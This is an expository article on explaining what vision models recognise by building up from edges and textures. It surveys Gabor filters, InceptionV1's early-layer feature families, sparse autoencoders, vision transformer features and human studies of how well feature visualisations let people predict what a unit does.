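# Explaining what vision models recognise by building up from edges and textures

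## What does it mean to explain a concept by edges and textures?

A vision model is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns something like the name of the object in it. An explanation that builds up from edges and textures starts with simple local properties of the image and follows the network's computation to the name. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces one network's "Granny Smith" label for a photograph back to features for green colour in the early layers and round shape further on. A later feature, which responds only to Granny Smith apples, combines the two and dominates the final decision.

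An edge is a boundary between light and dark or between two colours. A texture is a pattern whose local statistics repeat over a region, like fur or gravel, whatever the region's outline. Edges and textures make a good starting point because they are close to the pixels. A network's first layer acts directly on pixel values, so anyone can check what a first-layer unit responds to by reading its weights. A "Granny Smith feature" can't be checked this way, because its label comes from someone looking at the images that activate it. If an explanation of how the network builds this feature from simpler ones, such as green and round, holds up, it gives us more reason to trust the label.

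The idea came from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, described 303 cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. For each cell they looked for the receptive field, the region of the visual field where light could influence the cell's firing. They classed 233 cells as "simple". Straight boundaries divided a simple cell's field into parts where light excited the cell and parts where it inhibited it, so the cell responded best to a slit or an edge at one orientation and in one place. The other 70 were "complex", and many of these responded to a suitably oriented slit across much of a wider field. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell gets its orientation preference by pooling signals from earlier cells whose receptive fields lie along a line, as *Artificial Visual System for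 Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* recounts. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built an artificial network on this plan and added higher stages, whose cells responded to more complicated patterns over larger receptive fields. He conceded that the hierarchy "does not hold in its original form" as a description of the brain, since some complex cells receive input straight from an earlier relay, but he kept it as a model of the main flow of information. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, trace a line from Fukushima's network to the convolutional networks of 1989 and on to current models. Most people now probably meet the idea through pictures like those Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made in 2014 by projecting the activations of a trained network back into pixels, layer by layer. The pictures ran from corners and colour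 contrasts through textures to object parts and whole objects.

### Networks, features and concepts

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and sets any negative total to zero. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, with a constant of zero. Over even grey the products cancel and the total is 0. Over a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright (1) right-hand column, the total is 3. If that patch is turned by 90 degrees, the total is 0 again. So this filter is a crude detector of vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

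Each later layer applies the same operation to the previous layer's outputs. In such a network, a unit in the second layer draws on 5 by 5 pixels and a unit in the third on 7 by 7. Receptive fields therefore grow steadily with depth, and an early unit can respond only to something small.

Vision transformers work differently. The network cuts the image into square patches (16 by 16 pixels in a common version, which gives 196 patches for an image 224 pixels wide), turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which gives every patch a weighted mix of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. A feed-forward step then processes each patch's vector by itself. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

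$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FeedForward}(x')$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Yuille and Kersten contrast the fixed, local receptive fields of convolutional units with the long-range interactions that attention allows. After one attention step, a patch's vector can already carry information from the far corner of the image, so early features in a transformer are not necessarily local. Because blocks add to the stream, something that block 2 writes can remain more or less unchanged until block 11.

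In either architecture, a layer's state for one image or patch is a list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in this space, and its activation is roughly how far the vector extends along that direction. A direction along one axis corresponds to a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They also proposed that researchers study circuits, which are small sets of features and the weighted connections between them. Papers usually call these connections edges, but we call them links here to distinguish them from edges in images.

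A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "green" or "wheel". The features in a network are unlabelled, so a person has to match them to concepts and can get it wrong. Olah and colleagues note that people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates highly with the object. For example, a detector of fur texture would be active on most pictures of dogs, and a person who looked only at the photographs that activate it most might well label it "dog".

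Single neurons often make poor features. One neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. They call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

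Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. In InceptionV1 they found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal was spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This can work because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Cars and dogs can share neurons with little interference if they rarely appear in the same place. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the problem is worse in vision transformers than in convolutional networks.

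A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the common TopK version, with *x* for the layer's activation vector of *d* numbers and *z* for the activations of *f* dictionary features,

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

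The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, multiplies by a matrix to get a score for each of the *f* features, keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the remaining features' columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by its feature's activation. A feature's column is its direction in the layer. Training minimises the error $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Normally *f* is much larger than *d*, so the dictionary has room for separate entries for features that share neurons in the layer.

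The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and contains no term for human concepts, so whether a feature matches a concept has to be tested. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so some of the information in a layer stays in the error term, which no labelled feature describes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports no consensus on *f* and *k* for vision transformers, tries a range, and chooses autoencoders that leave less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

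Researchers test whether a feature matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or a typical value and measuring what changes.

### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Writers on vision models use "hierarchy" for three different relations. One is the order of the layers, in which layer 5 takes its input from layer 4. This order is part of the architecture, so it exists even in a network with random weights and implies nothing about what either layer represents.

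Composition is the relation of a whole to its parts. For instance, a car has wheels and windows, and a curve is made of short segments that each point along its tangent. In a network, composition means that earlier features, which detect the parts, activate a later feature, which detects the whole, often with constraints on where the parts are. For example, the InceptionV1 car detector responds to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part.

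Taxonomy relates a kind to a broader kind. For example, a border collie is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Nobody can assemble a border collie from "dog" and "animal", because the broader category applies wherever the narrower one does, to the same region of the image with the same edges and textures.

A vision network need not represent general concepts early, specific ones late and parts somewhere in between. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways for several layers, then merges them into neurons that respond to either. There the general feature comes after the specific ones, the reverse of a tree with "animal" at its root. This example involves pose rather than taxonomy, but a network could merge breeds into "dog" the same way. An explanation by edges and textures therefore has to follow how the network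 composes features, in the order it computes them, rather than how general they are.

### Hierarchical concept models that stop above edges

Much of the recent work presented as hierarchical explanation of images produces taxonomies or lists of parts. Most of it builds on the concept bottleneck model, a network that first scores an image against a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer. This makes the last step readable. Five variants from 2023 to 2026 add some kind of hierarchy, but in all five it begins at the output of an image encoder, so none of the computation from pixels to that output is explained.

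*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) describes the variant whose vocabulary sounds closest to edges and textures. The method uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space so that software can measure how well a phrase fits a picture. The upper level scores the whole image against phrases for scenes and objects, such as "Arctic fox", and the lower level scores each patch against phrases for attributes. The lower level is there because a model that scores only the whole image can recognise an elephant and then activate "tusks" and "wrinkled skin" when the picture shows neither.

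But the method computes these "low-level" concepts with the entire CLIP encoder, not from early-layer features. It treats each patch as a separate image, encodes it and compares the result with the text. The levels are also connected from the top down. An active high-level concept determines which attributes can count, and the model sets the others to zero. So the model can explain "Arctic fox" only with attributes that this concept already allows, which is close to the opposite of building up.

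Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, pair a classifier for specific classes (such as Tibetan mastiff) with one for their parent categories (such as dog). They asked GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising each class and filtered the answers into two concept lists. Both lists draw on the same encoder output, and neither feeds into the other. Training links the two levels. One loss term pushes them towards the same regions of the image, and another penalises clashes such as the class "golden retriever" with the parent category "cat". They leave out "animal" because its typical properties, such as being alive and breathing, are hard to ground in an image. Human evaluators found the explanations more interpretable than those of an earlier model, but their ratings don't establish what the encoder computed.

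The taxonomy becomes geometry in the work of Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*. Their explanation of a cat picture is a path through a tree of categories: animal, mammal, cat. Each category has a vector *a* in CLIP's space, and each step along the path is a difference between neighbours, so that

$$a_{\text{cat}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{mammal}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{mammal}})$$

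Given an image, the algorithm searches for a path whose weighted steps reconstruct the image's vector. The step from "bear" to "polar bear" is a difference between two of the encoder's output vectors. It might represent white fur, which is a colour and a texture, but the method does not trace which white or furry patches in the photograph moved the image vector in that direction.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, discover lower-level concepts instead of specifying them in advance. They start with a model that represents a coarse concept, such as "contains vegetables", with a vector for each image. They collect the vectors from images where the model predicts that the concept is present, train a sparse autoencoder on them and treat each resulting feature as a candidate sub-concept, such as "contains onions". A second model then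 estimates the probability of the coarse concept largely from the most probable of its sub-concepts. The explanation therefore builds upwards, but it starts from kinds of vegetable, such as onions, rather than from edges and textures.

A mixed case is Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, who train a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from CLIP's final layer and look for pairs of concepts that are active together. With $A_{vp}$ for the strength of concept *v* in patch *p*, they compute

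$$C_{uv} = \frac{\sum_{p:\,u,v\ \text{active}} A_{vp}}{\sum_{p:\,v\ \text{active}} A_{vp}}$$

and make *u* a parent of *v* when this share exceeds a threshold. Both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can then come out as children of "turtle", though the first is a kind of turtle and the second a part of one. The statistic cannot tell them apart. Wittenmayer and colleagues argue that relations from the data fit the model's own representations better than an imposed taxonomy would, and that seems right as far as it goes. But the two concepts sit in the same layer, and their joint activity there cannot show that the network computes either one from the other.

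### What a grounding claim asserts

Suppose someone says that a network's Granny Smith feature depends on green colour and round shape. This is a grounding claim, which explains a later feature in terms of low-level ones. It contains four assertions that each need different evidence.

1. The description of the low-level feature is correct. It responds to green, and not to foliage or to some texture that green things in the training images happen to share.
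2. The low-level feature feeds the later one. Some path of weights carries its activation there.
3. The later feature depends on it. On the images in question, taking the low-level feature away would change the later one.
4. The combination rule is known: whether one input is enough or all must be present, which inputs inhibit, and whether their positions matter.

Describing two features correctly does not show that they are linked, since both may respond to green apples while neither feeds the other. Even if a feature for green feeds a later apple feature, the later feature may not depend on it, because the apple's outline, stem and sheen might be enough to activate it without the green input. Links and dependence can also be real when the descriptions of the features are wrong.

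Knowing which features a unit depends on is not enough to determine the rule by which it combines them. Suppose a toy unit computes max(0, *g* + *r* − *b*), where *g* and *r* are 1 when green and round are present and 0 when they are absent. The unit is active only when both are present if *b* = 1.5, but when either is present if *b* = 0.5. The weights from green and round are the same in both versions. On a picture of a green apple, ablating green lowers the unit's activation in both, from 0.5 to 0 in the first and from 1.5 to 0.5 in the second. Someone who knows only the weights and that the activation fell can't tell whether the unit detects green round things or anything green or round, including oranges and lawns. For real units, the rule also depends on where the features are, since green inside a round outline is a different condition from green somewhere near one.

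Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for curve detectors in InceptionV1, which support these four assertions unevenly. Four of the seven support the description, using images optimised to excite the neuron, photographs that excite it, synthetic curves at controlled angles, and photographs rotated until the detector for the next orientation responds instead. In a fifth, they read a curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights, which is evidence about both the links and the rule. In a sixth, they examine which later features use the curve detectors. For the seventh, they set all the weights by hand according to the rule they had inferred and checked that the result behaved much like the original, which is a very direct test of the rule. None of the seven involves removing an earlier feature from the running network to see whether the curve detector still responds, so in this list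 the third assertion is supported only by inference from the weights.

Curve detectors are also an easy case, because they are only a short way above lines. An explanation that builds from edges to an apple needs all four assertions to be true at every step. If each step had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five steps in a five-step chain would be right about 59% of the time.

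## What do the first layers of a vision model detect?

The first layer of a convolutional network mostly detects oriented edges and contrasts between colours. Within the first five layers, the network also detects fur, small circles and changes in blur. Vision transformers add features for position. An explanation that builds up from early features has to start from this larger set.

### Gabor filters

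Researchers widely agree that Gabor filters often form in the first layer, according to an article on *curve detectors*. Neuroscientists use the same filters to model the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* explains that, in these models, the widths of a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions determine how fine a pattern the cell responds to most strongly.

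A Gabor filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that fades away from its centre. The weight at position (*x*, *y*) is

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda} + \varphi\right)$$

with $x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ and $y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$. The angle θ turns the stripes, λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, σ sets how far the patch extends and γ how elongated it is. The phase φ sets where the stripes fall. With θ at zero and φ at −90 degrees, the weights are negative just left of centre and positive just right of it, much like the 3 by 3 edge detector in the previous section.

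Adding 180 degrees to φ reverses the sign of every weight. Networks almost always learn both versions of a filter because they set negative totals to zero. The 3 by 3 filter gave 3 on a patch with a bright right-hand column. On a patch with a bright left-hand column, its total is −3, so it outputs 0, the same as for even grey. The filter with reversed signs gives 3 on that patch.

The pairs also help with position. Suppose a filter looks at stripes of its own width and orientation, shifted by an angle δ from the best alignment. Its total is roughly *A* cos δ, where *A* is the response at perfect alignment, so half of all shifts produce no output. Adding the output of the opposite filter gives |*A* cos δ|, which is still zero at two shifts in every cycle. A second pair, a quarter of a cycle away, fills those holes:

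$$|A\cos\delta| + |A\sin\delta|$$

This sum always lies between *A* and about 1.41*A*, so a unit that adds the outputs of the four filters responds about equally strongly wherever the stripes fall and whichever side of an edge is bright. The study notes *Goodfellow Deep Learning — Chapter 9.10* describe complex cells in much the same way, as pooling simple cells that share an orientation and a spatial frequency but differ in phase.

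### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues followed *Zoom In* with a catalogue of all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers. They sorted the units into families using images optimised to excite each unit, photographs that excite it, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. They call the families ad hoc. They studied some units in detail but spent only a few minutes on many others, so the share of units in each family is rough.

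The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 units, and 85% of its filters detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a blog post about the catalogue. The filters are messier than those in other networks. Olah and colleagues guess that the training signal barely reached them, since InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

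The second layer also has 64 units, each of which combines first-layer units at a single position. The most notable new family is the complex Gabor units, which work like the four-filter sum above. Each is excited by Gabor filters at similar orientations and by their opposites, so it still responds when an edge shifts slightly, whichever side is dark. Other units detect colour contrasts and depend less on exact position, or respond to coarser patterns.

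The third layer is the first to detect shapes. Each of its 192 units combines a 3 by 3 neighbourhood of second-layer outputs. About a quarter are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a set of stripes. There are also tiny curve detectors, corner detectors and one very tiny circle detector. These units also respond to inexact matches. An edge detector, for example, responds moderately to a small curve that runs tangent to the edge it detects. The layer also has many texture units, and colour units with a centre-surround layout, which respond to one colour in the middle and a contrasting one around it. In biological vision, centre-surround cells usually come before cells tuned to orientation, so InceptionV1 resembles the visual system but doesn't have its stages in the same order.

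The fourth layer has 256 units and much more variety, including larger curve detectors and detectors for small circles and eyes. It also has black-and-white detectors, which respond to the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights into them are negative, so any colour inhibits them, and they compute roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). A grounding claim about such a unit has to specify what must be missing from the image. Triangle detectors also appear in this layer, but later layers mostly seem to use them to detect several edges at once or, together with many other units, convex boundaries, so anyone who looks for triangles in later layers because of the name probably won't find them.

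The fifth layer has 480 units, and some detect features too complex to call low-level. It has crude detectors for small heads, S-shapes and spirals, and boundary detectors that combine several cues that one object has ended and another begun. Some units detect fur that parts like the hair on a person's head, by combining simpler fur units from the fourth layer so that their directions converge. Olah and colleagues connect these units to the large number of dogs in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which the network trained, so a network trained on street scenes might well lack them. Many other units in the layer have no simple description. They seem to be partway to detecting particular animal parts, but still respond to many other things.

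This is a much finer description than researchers had three years earlier, when *Feature Visualization — Appendix* introduced the fourth and fifth layers only as local textures. Automatic labelling doesn't recover this detail. One common method takes the region where a unit is active and the region people have labelled with a concept, and divides their overlap by their combined area. In MIT CSAIL's published results for a first layer with 96 units, only 13 reached 4% with any concept. The labels were words like "sky", "veined" and "red", none of which describes an oriented edge. In InceptionV1's fifth layer, the same approach matched one unit best with cats, though the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left.

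### High-low frequency detectors

Most people could have guessed that a vision network would have line and curve detectors. But fifteen units in the fourth layer, about 6% of it, respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these units, which the researchers had not expected to find. The units are a useful hard case for testing one worry about reading networks by hand, that people can only recognise features they already have in mind.

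In photographs, these units often respond where a sharp foreground object, such as the latticework of a microphone, meets a blurred background. They also respond where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so the boundary doesn't have to be between two objects. To test the description, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the orientation of the divide and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

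They then looked at how the network builds these units from the third layer. For each detector, the incoming weights form a table with one row per third-layer unit and one column per position. The researchers approximated this table as the sum of two components, each a fixed mixture of third-layer units multiplied by a spatial pattern of positive and negative weights. One mixture responded to fine patterns at any orientation and the other to coarse ones. The same two mixtures served all the detectors, and only the spatial pattern changed. Writing *H* for the response of the fine mixture and *L* for that of the coarse mixture, a simplified detector for detail on the left is

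$$r \approx \max\left(0,\ (H_{\text{left}} - H_{\text{right}}) + (L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{left}})\right)$$

When gravel fills the whole receptive field, both differences are zero, so the output is zero. When there is gravel on the left and clear sky on the right, both differences are positive. The real weights are less tidy. For example, the fine mixture also responds slightly to bright green and magenta.

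The network seems to use these units mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 fifth-layer units with the strongest weights from them, eight help detect some kind of boundary, and these eight mostly ignore which side has the detail. This use is inferred from the weights rather than tested by ablation. Similar detectors appear in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50), between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, so they are unlikely to be an accident of InceptionV1's training.

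Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found something similar. They looked for blur-selective units in AlexNet because some neurons in the visual cortex of macaques are selective for blur. They found a set of units that respond to boundaries between areas with different amounts of blur, and suggested that these might help to segment photographs.

Some neurons in mouse visual cortex resemble high-low frequency detectors, a parallel that Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in each animal and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to synthesise 20 images, as different from one another as possible, that should all excite the neuron to at least 85% of its response to the single best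 image. For many neurons, the 20 images had the same pattern in one part of the receptive field and different crops of one texture in the other. In 76.5% of neurons, the part with the variable texture responded best to finer patterns than the fixed part did.

The images came from a convolutional network, so the two-part structure might belong to the network rather than to the mouse. Ding and colleagues checked this by showing synthesised images to the same neurons in the living animals. Images assembled from a fixed part and a texture part evoked 86% of the response to the original 20 images, whereas images made only of texture evoked 31%. This is good evidence that the structure exists in the mouse neurons. The evidence that the neurons detect object boundaries is weaker, because it comes from the network's predictions rather than from recordings. When the researchers filled object and background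 with stripes, the network predicted that 99.1% of neurons would prefer an image with a boundary. It is also unknown whether primates have such neurons, and a similar response doesn't show that mouse cortex and InceptionV1 produce it in the same way.

### Features that single neurons miss

The catalogue described neurons individually, so it could not describe features that the network spreads over several neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of neurons they describe. InceptionV1 splits the fourth and fifth layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and she used only one branch from each.

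Earlier work found a family of curve-detecting neurons in the fifth layer, each tuned to its own orientation, but no neuron responded well to some orientations in between. Gorton tested the SAE features on synthetic curves with a range of orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to the missing orientations. The network therefore seems to represent curves at those orientations with combinations of neurons.

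It is less clear how many curve detectors this adds to the vocabulary. Orientation is continuous, and a larger dictionary can divide it more finely. A curve halfway between two known orientations may get its own SAE feature just because it often activates both neighbouring detectors at once. Such a feature shows that the layer carries information about the new orientation, but probably not that the network treats that orientation as separate.

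The SAEs also split some neurons that had been hard to describe. Olah and colleagues had failed to place one second-layer neuron in any family, and Gorton's SAE split it into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. A fifth-layer neuron that responded to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, was split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

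The most informative case is a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE. She trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity, which pushes an SAE to use fewer features at a time. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve features grew. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents all these cases as examples of what she thinks is a general trend, which she did not test systematically.

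### Patches and positions in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* contains a much larger survey of the residual stream at all layers of three transformers. One was trained on labelled images, another is CLIP, and the third is DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. The researchers trained an SAE at each layer and annotated 200 features per layer in each model, 6,600 in total. Their categories included line, shape, colour, texture, object and position. In all three models, colour and line features were common in early layers, and object features were common in late layers.

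To check whether SAE features are easier to understand than neurons, the researchers mixed the two and drew 640 visualisations per layer. Raters scored each one as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0) without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 students with no background in the field, who spent about two hours each. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. A high score means that people saw what the example images had in common, but they might not have been able to predict the feature's response to a new image.

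The early features seemed uninterpretable at first because many are active in only one or a few patches of an image, and the whole photograph shows little about what activates them. They made sense once the researchers displayed the patches that activated them most. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but it doesn't respond when a corner falls across several patches. InceptionV1's first layer doesn't have these blind spots because it moves its filters across the image two pixels at a time. A transformer with 16-pixel patches divides the image before it computes anything, so a corner can be split between patches. Moving a photograph by eight pixels could therefore change which corner features are active.

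The curve detectors look more like those in convolutional networks. The researchers drew synthetic curves at different angles and curvatures inside the patches and plotted each feature's strongest response at each angle. Every curve detector in the second layer of the label-trained transformer had its own preferred angle, and together they covered the whole range, much as in InceptionV1. The researchers looked for curve detectors because of earlier work on convolutional networks, so the match shows that transformers have this family too, but not that the two kinds of model detect the same features overall. It's still a substantial finding, because nothing in a transformer's architecture slides small filters over the image.

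Other features respond to where a patch is, whatever it contains. To find them, the researchers measured how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature is active:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of patches, $f_p$ is how often the feature is active at position *p*, and *f* is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally common everywhere scores 0. One that is always active in one column of a 14 by 14 grid and never elsewhere scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Early position detectors pick out particular rows, columns or patches, while later ones cover vaguer regions, and together they cover the entire image. Position detectors exist because a transformer adds a code for position to each patch's vector, as language models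 do for words.

An explanation of a transformer's decision may therefore trace a later feature back to "left-hand column", which is neither an edge nor a texture and cannot be found in the patch's pixels. Lines and curves are more likely to provide terms that apply across architectures. Corner features like the one above depend partly on the image and partly on the grid, so their labels should mention both.

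Raters found features in the middle layers harder to interpret than those in the early and late layers. The researchers give examples such as the subtle space between two objects and vanishing points. The half-formed animal parts in InceptionV1's fifth layer are already somewhat hard to interpret. An explanation that builds up from edges to a dog has to include these layers, and some of its steps there may have no name that people would readily recognise.

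## How far can pictures of features be trusted?

Researchers usually call a unit a "fur detector" or a "wheel detector" after looking at pictures of what excites it. A wrong name affects every explanation that uses the unit. Suppose someone explains a car feature by a "wheel" feature that actually responds to any dark circle. Readers will wrongly expect the car feature to ignore a dark dinner plate.

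### Two kinds of picture

The simpler kind of picture is a photograph. Researchers run the network on a large collection, such as the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and look at the nine or so that activate the feature most strongly. But things that often occur together, such as fur and dogs, are hard to tell apart this way. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve detectors contain clocks, so someone who saw only these might call it a clock detector.

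Feature visualisation is an attempt to avoid this problem by building a picture from scratch. The procedure starts from random noise and works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. With *a*(*x*) for the feature's activation on image *x*, the aim is to find

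$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

Here *R* is a penalty, or regulariser, on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. In a convolutional network, *a* is often the average of a unit's activation over all positions, which is one reason the same motif tends to fill the whole picture.

Researchers add the penalty because maximising activation alone often produces fine, high-frequency noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares this noise to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers because earlier pictures were hard to recognise. Many later studies use the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017). Common regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image between steps, or jitter and rotate it so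 that only patterns that still cause activation after small movements become stronger. Researchers also change the parametrisation, the set of numbers that the procedure adjusts. The procedure can adjust the strengths of waves of different widths that add up to the image, instead of pixel values, which makes it easier for broad patterns to form.

All of these choices affect the picture. For example, if pixels range from 0 to 1, the total for the 3 by 3 detector of vertical edges from the first section is highest, at 3, when the left column is black and the right column is white. The middle column has weights of zero, so its pixels can take any value without changing the total. If we add a small penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, the best image has a middle column of exactly 0.5, which creates a smooth ramp from black to white. The ramp comes entirely from the penalty,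 since the filter responds just as strongly to a sharp step.

Features further up can have optimal images that differ much more. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars could yield a picture of either, depending on the noise the optimisation starts from. The same could happen with a unit that merges left-facing and right-facing dog heads. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* warns that a picture may show only one "facet" of a feature, and that optimisation generally gives a single extreme example. Optimising several images at once and rewarding differences between them partly solves this problem. When researchers did this for the curve detectors, they still got only curves, which is good evidence that the detectors don't respond equally strongly to something else.

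Picking the run with the highest activation doesn't solve the problem either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model that predicts brain responses to images and other stimuli. For a brain region that responds to faces, every run produced something face-like, but the clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing by eye from several runs. This would make the pictures easier to read, but the researcher's expectations would have more influence on which ones are published.

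### What people can predict from the pictures

If the pictures explain a unit, they should help people predict what it does. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw reference pictures that excited a unit very strongly and others that excited it very little. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and chose which would excite it more. In the first experiment, with ten people, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Photographs also gave higher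 accuracy when the researchers used units chosen for their clear visualisations.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right for a network that classifies photographs. But advocates of synthetic images mainly argue that they isolate the cause of a response. In photographs, a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's face, while a synthetic image might show just the eye.

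Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square to leave the activation as high as possible in one copy and as low as possible in the other. Participants then chose the copy that they thought excited the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference pictures, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs or mixtures of the two. Always choosing the copy with the main object left visible scores 63%. So the synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A square that size may cover both the eye and much of the face, so the test could have missed a finer kind of causal understanding.

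Both experiments used InceptionV1, and larger models might have had clearer units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of task on nine models, with 84 randomly chosen units and at least 63 participants per model. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every model, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every model.

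The same study found that these scores depend heavily on using extreme test images. For two of the models, the researchers drew the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. This is a serious problem for explanations of ordinary images, where few features are at their maximum. People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most may have little idea of what it does on other images.

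Depth made no consistent difference. In most of the nine models, early units were about as easy to interpret as late ones, and in the two CLIP models the early units were harder. The study excluded the first convolutional layers because researchers can read those filters directly. Above those layers, there is no general reason to trust pictures of low-level features more than pictures of high-level ones.

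In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the task itself. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% on a convolutional network called ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because they could use the weakly exciting references to rule out one of the two options. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 study, with 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the transformer does better when scores are measured from these baselines. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images probably holds despite this flaw, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed only strongly exciting references. The occlusion experiment used a different task and had its own baseline without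 pictures.

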